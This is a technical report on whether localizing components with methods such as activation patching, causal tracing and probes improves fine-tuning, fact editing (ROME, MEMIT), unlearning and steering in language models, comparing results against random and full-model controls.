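# Does targeting localized components improve fine-tuning, unlearning and steering?

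## What is being compared, and what makes the comparison fair

Localization, in research on language models, means working out which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. It is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Some researchers pursue it for its own sake, while others want to use it to modify models. If a few parts of a model account for what it can say about a subject, an engineer who wants to change that might do better to change only those parts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, call this approach "locate-then-update" and describe it as a predominant way of adjusting models after their main training.

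To test whether targeting localized components helps, researchers change the model at those components, change it somewhere else for comparison, and see which change works better. Studies differ in where they make the comparison change and how they measure success, and the result depends heavily on both choices.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 12 in GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it is cheap to run, and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward block). Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each computes something from the vector and adds the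 result back in, so that after layer $\ell$

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention block has made its addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some layer in between cancels it.

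An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel (GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, 144 in all), and each head moves information from one token's position to another's. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads' outputs add up, so an experimenter can silence one head without changing the others in the block. MLP blocks work on each position separately. They often retrieve facts, according to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

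In this report, a component is any part of a model that an experimenter can change separately, such as a layer, head, MLP block, neuron or weight. Weights are numbers set by training that stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are numbers the model computes anew for each input. Localization methods mostly examine activations, but fine-tuning and unlearning change weights. A study that uses these methods to choose which weights to change therefore assumes that activations can identify the right ones, and that assumption needs evidence.

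### Scoring a component

Activation patching is the standard way to measure how much a component matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation of one component, say the MLP block of layer 6, with the saved one. Everything downstream runs as usual. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that block carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest.

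One way to score a layer is to track the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Suppose (these numbers are invented) this difference is −4 on the Colosseum prompt and +4 on the Louvre prompt, and patching layer 6 moves it from −4 to +2. That is six of the eight points between the two prompts, so layer 6 scores 0.75.

A component's score depends on the pair of prompts as well as on the component. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so components that handle English or geography in general will not show up. Patching from the Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead finds the components that track the language. The score also depends on the direction of copying. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests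 whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree because some models have backup heads that take over when the usual head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, which makes the original head look much less important than it is. Causal tracing, the version of patching that researchers have used to choose layers for editing facts, makes its second prompt by adding random noise to the first. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that such choices of corruption and metric can change the result.

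Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, which becomes expensive when there are thousands of heads or millions of neurons. Attribution patching is the shortcut. As set out by Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, it estimates the effect of a patch as

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{destination}}) \cdot \nabla_a M,$$

the difference between the two saved activations multiplied by the gradient of the output metric $M$, that is, by how fast $M$ changes as the activation changes. In the example, the source is the Louvre run and the destination is the Colosseum run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. Nanda put the saving at about 30,000-fold for scoring each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

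Attribution patching assumes that the model responds linearly, which it often doesn't. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with true patching effects on the five most important components. The average error was between about 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. One head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, had already identified two ways the method misses components that matter. So when a study localizes by attribution patching and finds no benefit from intervening on the chosen components, one possible explanation is that it chose the wrong ones.

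Unlike both, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a component's activations, such as whether the landmark is in France or Italy. Nothing in the model changes during the test. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that component, but not whether the model uses it there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and patching disagreed in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little.

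### What counts as success

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and the localized version freezes every weight outside the selected components. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, measure acquisition (the model gets it right on direct and reworded questions), transfer (it gets it right in new kinds of context) and boundedness (it leaves the new behaviour out where it doesn't belong). When they taught Llama-3.1-8B made-up words for existing concepts, training only early layers gave 97.2% acquisition, close to the 99.7% from training all layers. Boundedness was better with only early layers trained (68.0% against 39.7%), but transfer was 44.3 points higher with all layers trained. Which method looks better therefore depends on which of these outcomes a study reports.

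A side effect is any change in behaviour or ability that the intervention was not meant to cause, and poor boundedness is one kind. Side effects matter a lot in unlearning, which aims to remove something, such as knowledge useful for cyber-attacks, while leaving everything else intact. The obvious measures are accuracy on the material to forget and accuracy on the rest, but neither shows whether the knowledge is gone or has only become hard to elicit.

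The relearning test checks whether information is still in a model's weights after unlearning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses facts chosen so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the others, such as the years of unrelated events. Deeb and Roger unlearn all the facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and measure its accuracy on the remaining fifth. If the model can now answer questions about these held-back facts, which were not in the retraining data, the information must have been in the weights all along. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the held-back facts divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's main training, every method they tried had a recovery rate of at least 88% when the unlearning was mild enough to preserve other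 abilities.

More recent figures look similar. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B. RMU is a widely used method that pushes a model's activations on the forbidden material towards a random vector. Accuracy on cyber-security questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, but retraining on the other questions brought it back to 54.6%. RMU also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 65.1% to 52.8%.

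A good relearning result can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some unlearned models recovered very little under retraining because their general behaviour had collapsed. A relearning result is therefore informative only alongside a measure of side effects.

Steering leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations at a chosen place while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Steering succeeds if it shifts behaviour as intended, such as toward more truthful answers, at a strength that keeps the text fluent and other abilities intact. Raising $\alpha$ tends to increase both the shift and the damage, so a difference between two layers tested at a single strength may reflect the choice of strength more than the choice of layer.

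### Three questions that often run together

Papers commonly report that localization helps, and the claim can rest on any of three comparisons.

There are three ways to test whether localization helps. The first is to compare intervening on the localized components with a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same number, type and size. This isolates the value of knowing where to intervene. Some studies also compare against a simple rule, such as choosing the largest weights or gradients, which is harder to beat than random selection. The second is to compare against the unrestricted baseline, in which the same intervention can change every component. This comparison matters in practice because an engineer would otherwise train everything. The third is to check whether, across many possible locations, a higher localization score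 goes with a better result.

An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. A model with 1,000 components scores 60% on an arithmetic test. Researchers localize 50 components for arithmetic and train only those. For comparison, they separately train 20 random sets of 50 components and the whole model. Here are two possible outcomes.

| Components trained | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
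| All 1,000 | 70% | 88% |
| 50 random (20 sets) | 75–81%, mean 78% | 75–81%, mean 78% |
| 50 localized | 79% | 84% |

In outcome A, localized training beats full training by nine points, which would look like a success if those were the only two arms. But the random sets do just as well, so the gain comes from training fewer components, regardless of which ones. In outcome B, the localized set beats every random set, so localization identified useful components to train. Full training still produces better arithmetic, though, so it is the better choice if arithmetic is all that matters, unless its side effects are worse.

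Real experiments have produced results like outcome A. In *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026), restricting fine-tuning to randomly selected parameters raised one reported score from 69.27 under full fine-tuning to 88.31. In steering, random heads have sometimes done as well as selected ones.

Suppose that in outcome B the researchers sort all 1,000 components by score into 20 groups of 50 and train each group separately. The top group reaches 84%, and the other 19 all reach about 78%, with no trend by score. The localized set still beats the random control, but the score doesn't help in choosing between the fifth group and the fifteenth. Conversely, each high-scoring component might do well when trained alone, but fifty of them might have overlapping effects and together do no better than a random set.

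Even small comparisons give mixed evidence on whether scores predict results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. In both, a probe at a central layer detected the information of interest. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL neither that nor a broader intervention had the intended selective effect.

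### How a comparison becomes unfair

Unequal numbers of trainable weights are the most common problem. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a setting called the rank. With the same rank everywhere, training all 32 layers involves four times as many weights as training a window of eight. To equalize the counts, they ran two extra comparisons, one that raised the rank in the eight-layer window from 8 to 32, and one that lowered it across all 32 layers from 8 to 2. The main patterns largely held up, which makes their claims about location much more believable.

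Training settings can also favour one arm in ways that are harder to notice. The usual cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A rate that suits a whole model may be too low for a small set of components, which makes localization look worse than it is. If the rate is instead tuned for the small set, it may damage the whole model and make localization look better than it is. Tuning each arm separately fixes this but takes more compute. Ramnauth and Scassellati chose the number of training examples using only the full-stack arm and then held it fixed, which if anything favours full-stack training.

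Random sets need a similar mix of components to the localized set. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits, which are small sets of components that together account for a model's performance on a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, whole MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components but as much as 41% of a circuit. A plain random draw would consist almost entirely of attention heads, and removing a few heads does far less harm than removing whole MLP blocks. Removing the circuit would therefore do more harm than removing the random set, whatever the task. Their control matched both the number and the type of components. Random sets also need to match the localized set by layer, since a head in the first layer feeds everything after it.

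Li and Subramani also removed the circuit for a different task, which is a stricter control than removing random components. Removing a task's own circuit hurt performance more than removing matched random components. But with one of their two localization methods, it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit; with the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits at this scale consist largely of general-purpose parts, so localized changes may well affect other tasks.

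A single random draw is weak evidence. In outcome A above, one draw could have scored 81% and beaten the localized set, or 75% and lost to it, and either could have been reported as the main result. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) used 120 layer-matched draws for each random seed. It also used separate data for selecting heads and evaluating them. Without that separation, the top few components out of hundreds will include some that scored high by luck on the selection examples, and evaluating them on the same examples counts that luck again as an effect.

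### Matched controls in practice

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (October 2026), Huang combines most of these safeguards in one small experiment on ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero and measuring how much worse the model performs. The task for GPT-2 small was copying. After four words and then the first three of them again, the model should produce the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn on 100 examples, selected the five whose removal hurt performance most, and tested those five on 100 new examples.

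Removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, cutting its probability by about a third. For heads drawn at random from the whole model, the average drop was 0.029 nats. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, so Huang also drew heads from the same layers as the selected ones, and for these the average drop was 0.051 nats. None of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an effect as the selected five.

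The five GPT-2 heads matter for copying, but they may also matter for much else. To test whether they were specific to copying, Huang subtracted their effect on an arithmetic task from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads, and roughly 8% of the random draws did at least as well as the selected heads. In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and about 27% of draws matched it. The selected heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, did pass this test.

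The experiment also revealed an easy programming mistake. One natural way to code "zero out this head" acts after the attention block has mixed its heads' outputs, so it removes a blend of all of them. The top five heads selected this way included none of the correct top five.

Huang's result clearly shows that removing the localized heads does more damage than removing random ones. It doesn't establish that training those heads, or adding a vector to their output, would improve anything. Showing that requires an experiment that makes the change and runs the same controls on the outcome.

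## Editing facts at the layers that causal tracing points to

A method for rewriting single facts in a language model once seemed to provide such an experiment. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. It then changed the weights there and checked whether the model's answer changed.

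Adding noise to the tokens of the subject's name (such as "Space Needle") lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the original activation of layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

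Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), builds on that picture. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key $k_*$ that the block computes at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over many contexts, and searches by gradient descent for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then sets

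$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys the block usually receives, and including it limits the edit's effect on other facts. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text.

ROME outperformed fine-tuning on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues built to insert into a model. After a ROME edit, the new answer outranked the old one on 96.4% of reworded prompts, and similar subjects kept their correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% and 40.4% on the same two measures. Constrained fine-tuning, which caps how far each weight can move, scored 48.7% and 70.3%. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at each layer and token, edits generalized best at the last subject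 token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Because this matched the causal tracing results, they took it as confirmation that facts are stored there.

But the match was between two averages over many facts. It would also appear if the middle layers were good places to write any fact, regardless of where the old one was stored. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing one fact to layer 15 and another to layer 20 gives no reason to edit them at different layers.

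### Does the tracing effect predict edit success?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing results for each fact. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact facts that it already completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and its multi-layer successor MEMIT edit. The tracing effect peaked in layers 1–3 for some and in layers 16–20 for others, but editing within layers 4–9 still changed them.

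Hase and colleagues applied ROME to every fact at nine layers spread from the first to the last. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.95 scores about 0.95. For each fact and layer they also computed the tracing effect, the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored five adjacent MLP layers centred there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

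They then ran regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could account for.

| Predictor of ROME's rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

So once someone knows which layer an edit went into, knowing how strongly that fact traces to that layer adds 0.1 percentage points.

Nearly all of the variation behind the 94.7% must come from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, since ROME averaged above 96% at every other layer tested. The figure is therefore not evidence that the layer needs careful choosing. The high success rate also weakens the test, because edits that almost always succeed leave little for the tracing effect to explain. The results for reworded prompts are more informative, because the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation there, leaving much more for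 tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect raised the total only to 30.3%.

However, if tracing is useful because it points, on average, to a good layer for all facts, the regression attributes that benefit to the layer. The 0.1 points are therefore evidence against tracing each fact to decide where to edit it, but much weaker evidence on whether to use an average trace to pick one layer for all facts. Hase and colleagues also credited tracing with revealing the role of MLP blocks at the last subject token, where ROME works best.

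### Making the edit resemble the tracing

Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong task for testing whether it helps to know where the truth is stored. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four others, which they illustrated with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The original task was to make GPT-J answer "Sweden". In the variants, they

- trained the model to give whatever answer it had produced when they added noise to the subject (tracing reversal);
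- lowered the probability of "Spain" (fact erasure);
- raised the probability of "Spain" (fact amplification);
- kept the noise on the subject and trained the model to answer "Spain" regardless (fact forcing).

They ran each task with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five.

The tracing effect added at most 0.3 points of explained variance for erasure, the task where one would most expect the storage location to matter. Only fact forcing showed much of a link. With constrained fine-tuning, tracing added 2.7 points for one-layer edits and 3.2 for five-layer edits, compared with at most 1.5 in any other task. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing. Amplification has the same goal without the noise and showed a weaker link, so Hase and colleagues attributed the difference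 to the noisy input. Even for fact forcing, they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Their explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can add enough to override what several earlier or later layers contribute. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they wrote. On this view, tracing shows where the unedited model carries information, which need not be the best place to overwrite it. They did not test this hypothesis, and they noted a difficulty with it. Reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the layer at which information enters ought to matter.

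### How far the result reaches

Hase and colleagues edited one fact at a time, using short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters. Within those limits, the result held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and when they localized by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. They tuned the editing methods' settings at layer 6, which could have put other layers at a disadvantage, but most of them still did well.

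A more serious reply is that causal tracing may localize facts poorly, in which case its failure is weak evidence against localization in general. The layer a fact traces to can change when only the wording of the prompt does. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 16 for "is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third phrasing. These are only a few prompts, but a score this unstable would be a poor guide to which single layer to edit. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that in GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule traced to layers 2–4, while particular instances of it traced to layers 13–15. Researchers have since tried to localize facts by finding the mechanism that looks them up, mostly for unlearning.

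### Later tests of where to edit

Some developers of editing methods still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) describes a method that edits the six adjacent layers with the largest summed tracing effect, and in Llama-3.1-8B the effect was strongest in layers 2–8. But Yang, Tang and colleagues compared locations directly in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) and found that a much later layer could be a good choice. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 new facts, one location at a time. In Llama-3-8B, they tested five choices of module in each of 32 layers, for a total of 160 locations.

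The model learned the new facts almost perfectly at nearly every edit location. Edits to early layers, roughly 3–8, generalized best to reworded questions, which fits the tracing results. General abilities such as mathematics and translation survived best when the edit was in later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritized those abilities and chose one MLP matrix in layer 22 for Llama-3-8B, though they chose layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. They ruled out training several layers or the whole model because both did so badly. Restricting the edit clearly helped, but the best location depended on the model and on which side effects mattered most.

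Neither Hase and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared traced layers with random ones. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, did, using an improved version of ROME. They also tested a gradient rule of their own. For each layer $L$, it adds up

$$\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{old answer}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(\text{new answer})$$

over a sample of facts, where $\ell$ is the model's loss and $\theta_L$ the layer's weights, and picks the layer with the largest total after excluding outliers. The table gives their overall score on ZSRE, a set of factual questions, as a percentage. It combines success on the edited question, rewordings and related questions with how well unrelated answers survive.

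| Model | Random layer (mean of 3) | Traced layer | Gradient-chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 63.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 83.1 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 70.9 | 75.1 | 78.2 |

Traced layers beat random ones in all three models, which is evidence that an average trace carries some information about where to edit, although the control was only three random layers. In Gemma3-12B, the traced layer scored higher overall because it disturbed fewer unrelated answers (94.2% unchanged against 79.9% for random layers), but it did worse than random on reworded questions (70.4% against 76.9%). The gradient rule's layer did better than the traced layer on rewordings (88.0%) but left fewer unrelated answers unchanged (77.4%). Gradient rules aren't reliably better than tracing, either. In GPT-2 XL, an older rule that uses only the new answer's gradient picked a layer that scored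 40.6% on rewriting biographical facts, compared with 68.9% for the traced layer.

Trying every layer worked better than any of these rules on the same biographical facts. Datta and colleagues edited about 30 held-out facts at each layer of GPT-2 XL, chose the best layer, and reached 82.6% on the remaining facts. They found that choosing a separate layer for each fact added little. On CounterFact, editing GPT-2 XL at the best single layer rewrote 98.7% of facts, compared with 100% when using the best layer for each fact. Speed isn't much of a reason to use tracing, since in some of their runs it took about as long as trying every layer. Their gradient rule was 30 to 60 times faster than that.

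Editing traced layers has also improved generalization over a crude default in models that handle images as well as text. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), using traced layers in Gemma3 instead of the last three layers raised one generalization score from 70.9 to 75.0, but the corresponding score for preserving other answers fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

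How closely average tracing effects match editing success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo used MEMIT to insert 500 facts at once and moved a four-layer editing window through each model. In LLaDA, ranking the windows by tracing effect gave almost the same order as ranking them by edit success (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other localization methods agreed with tracing in Dream, so a faulty trace is an unlikely explanation. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them directly.

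Causal tracing has been more reliable for choosing which token to edit than for choosing which layer. In LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, edits at the last token of the subject's name succeeded 95% of the time, while edits one token later succeeded only 41% of the time. The trace was still only approximately right about the token. In the small model DiffuGPT-m, it peaked at the first token of the name, where 62% of edits succeeded, compared with 91% at the last token.

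## Unlearning facts in the layers that look them up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that knowing where a model stores a fact could still be useful even if causal tracing is a poor way to find out. Tracing scores a component by its effect on the model's output, so they expect it to favour components that deliver an answer over components that supply the fact. In their experiments, training the layers that supply the fact removed it more thoroughly than training the components that tracing identified, and usually more thoroughly than training the whole model.

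### Fact lookup and attribute extraction

The argument builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Like Meng and colleagues, Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks add information at the last token of the subject's name and that attention later carries the answer, "Apple", to the end of the prompt. But they placed the first stage in the early layers, not the middle ones. Guo and colleagues call the two stages fact lookup and attribute extraction.

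To see what the early layers add, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of words, as if it were the model's final output. For "Iron Man", the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of the top 50 words that were related to the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. To see when this information moves to the last token of the prompt, they stopped that token from attending to the subject over several adjacent layers. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

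The two stages overlap. Geva and colleagues saw the extraction pattern in about 70% of predictions. They also found that the extracting heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so some factual knowledge sits in the later stage. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that recall combines several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the right answer add up, so disabling one may leave others working.

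Still, the split implies that unlearning should be harder to bypass or undo when it targets the early MLP blocks instead of the attention heads. Suppose training disables the heads that carry "basketball" from Jae Crowder's name to the end of "Jae Crowder plays the sport of". The information is still present at his name, so other heads could pick it up when the question comes in another format, and a little retraining might repair the original heads. If training instead stops the early MLP blocks from adding "basketball" at his name, later components can't extract it.

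Guo and colleagues use the term output tracing for methods that score components only by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing and attribution patching. They hypothesize that these methods favour extraction components because those affect the answer strongly and directly, while lookup is spread over many MLP blocks. In Gemma-7B, both methods did give later MLP blocks the highest scores, but in Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing also identified some of the early lookup blocks.

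Output tracing can point to different stages at different token positions. In Llama-3.2, *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found large effects in the early MLP blocks at the subject's last token, but the largest effects at the prompt's last token were in later layers, particularly in attention. Output tracing can therefore find lookup components if the experimenter looks at the subject's last token.

### Finding the lookup layers

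For the sports experiments, Guo and colleagues used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. They trained a probe at every layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers over which probe accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and 2–8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They then trained only the MLP blocks in those layers.

Rising probe accuracy doesn't show which component made the sport readable, so this is not a causal localization. An ablation in Gemma-7B provides a little causal evidence. Guo and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head after layer 7 with its average, and the probes could still predict the sport about as well. But some heads between layers 2 and 7 affected the probes. They left those heads out because earlier research had attributed most of the lookup to MLP blocks, so their choice of MLP blocks rests partly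 on that research.

CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so for these facts they used path patching. This is activation patching restricted to one route, so that only a chosen receiver gets the replaced output of a chosen sender. The selection took two steps:

1. Patch the direct route from each attention head and MLP block to the output, and measure the change in the raw score for the right answer minus that for a wrong one. The components with large effects are the extraction components.
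2. Patch the routes from each MLP block to those extraction components, and keep the blocks that change the same difference by more than 0.02.

In Gemma-2-9B, path patching selected 11 MLP blocks, in layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17. Unlike probing, path patching is causal. Like output tracing, it measures effects on the output, but it counts only the influence that passes through the extraction components.

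### The training and the comparisons

For unlearning, Guo and colleagues minimized

$$aF + bR + cG.$$

Here $F = -\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. $F$ approaches zero as the model stops giving that answer, whereas maximizing the usual loss would keep pushing $p$ down and do more damage. $R$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the other athletes, $G$ is the same loss on general text, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each part counts. For editing, a loss that rewards a chosen false answer replaces $F$.

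They ran several tasks on the three models. In some they removed a whole sport or replaced it with golf. In others they gave 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport, or rewrote 16 or 64 CounterFact facts, sometimes in batches. They compared the lookup layers with

- the whole model ("nonlocalized");
- all MLP blocks;
- randomly chosen components of any type;
- randomly chosen MLP blocks;
- components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, with and without attention.

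The lookup, traced and random sets had the same number of trainable weights.

### The basketball experiment

In the simplest test, Guo and colleagues made Gemma-7B unlearn that basketball players play basketball. They trained on prompts of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", then tested the model with the same wording and with four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy in percent. Lower is better in the two basketball columns.

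| Components trained | Basketball players, trained wording | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |

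The attribution-patching row matches the lookup hypothesis's prediction. The model never gave the right sport in the trained wording, but it still picked it in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 11.0% when training targeted the lookup layers instead. Training the lookup layers had a much smaller advantage over training the whole model, at 8.6 points on multiple choice and 1.8 points on MMLU.

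Random components are a weak control here. Training them didn't remove the facts even in the trained wording, so their multiple-choice score can't show whether forgetting carries over to a new format. Replacing "basketball" with "golf" gives a fairer comparison, because training random components did change the answers in the trained wording. The model kept only 1.8% of its original answers in that wording, but 83.9% in multiple choice. It kept 3.5% and 25.7% after training the lookup layers, and 0.0% and 37.6% after training the whole model.

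A larger problem is that all the forgotten athletes share one answer, which none of the retained athletes have. A model that just stopped answering "basketball" would get a perfect score in all three sports columns. The accuracies also come from players held out of the unlearning data, so the model lost a whole category and not just the facts in that data. Its multiple-choice accuracy of 11.0% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests it was avoiding the answer.

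### Separate facts

Tasks in which the forgotten facts have different answers are therefore more informative. When Gemma-7B unlearned 16 athletes from all three sports, training the lookup layers reduced accuracy on them to 3.4% in the trained wording and 17.5% in multiple choice. Training all MLP blocks reduced it to 0.3% and 28.1%. Training the whole model reduced it to only 20.3% and 39.1%, and left accuracy on other athletes at 57.0%, compared with 97.5% after training the lookup layers. Training either of the output-tracing sets unlearned almost nothing.

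Guo and colleagues later averaged editing results over three models and over sets of 16 and 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers chose the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited with causal tracing or without localization. Editing the lookup layers also worked better than editing random MLP blocks, which is the better-matched control. But when the edit replaced an entire sport, most methods did about equally well.

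The first CounterFact experiment can be used to check the explanation, because Guo and colleagues also counted how many of the lookup weights each method could change. All five methods in the next table completely removed the original answers when the prompts used the trained wording.

| Components trained in Gemma-2-9B | Share of lookup weights included | Original answer chosen in multiple choice |
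|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 9.1% | 94.4% |
| Causal tracing | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Lookup layers | 100% | 29.5% |
| All MLP blocks | 100% | 39.0% |
| Whole model | 100% | 41.1% |

Among the three localized sets, those with more of the lookup weights left fewer original answers. In the last two rows, training could change every lookup weight and also the extraction components, and the results were somewhat worse than with the lookup layers alone. These results fit the hypothesis, but three sets in one model are only weak evidence.

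Causal tracing selected more lookup weights (411 million) than extraction weights (about 317 million) in this model, so it is too simple to call it a method for finding extraction weights. On reworded prompts, unlearning in the weights it selected worked as well as unlearning in the lookup layers, with 3.2% of the original answers remaining compared with 3.5%. Unlearning in the lookup layers worked better only when the answer format changed.

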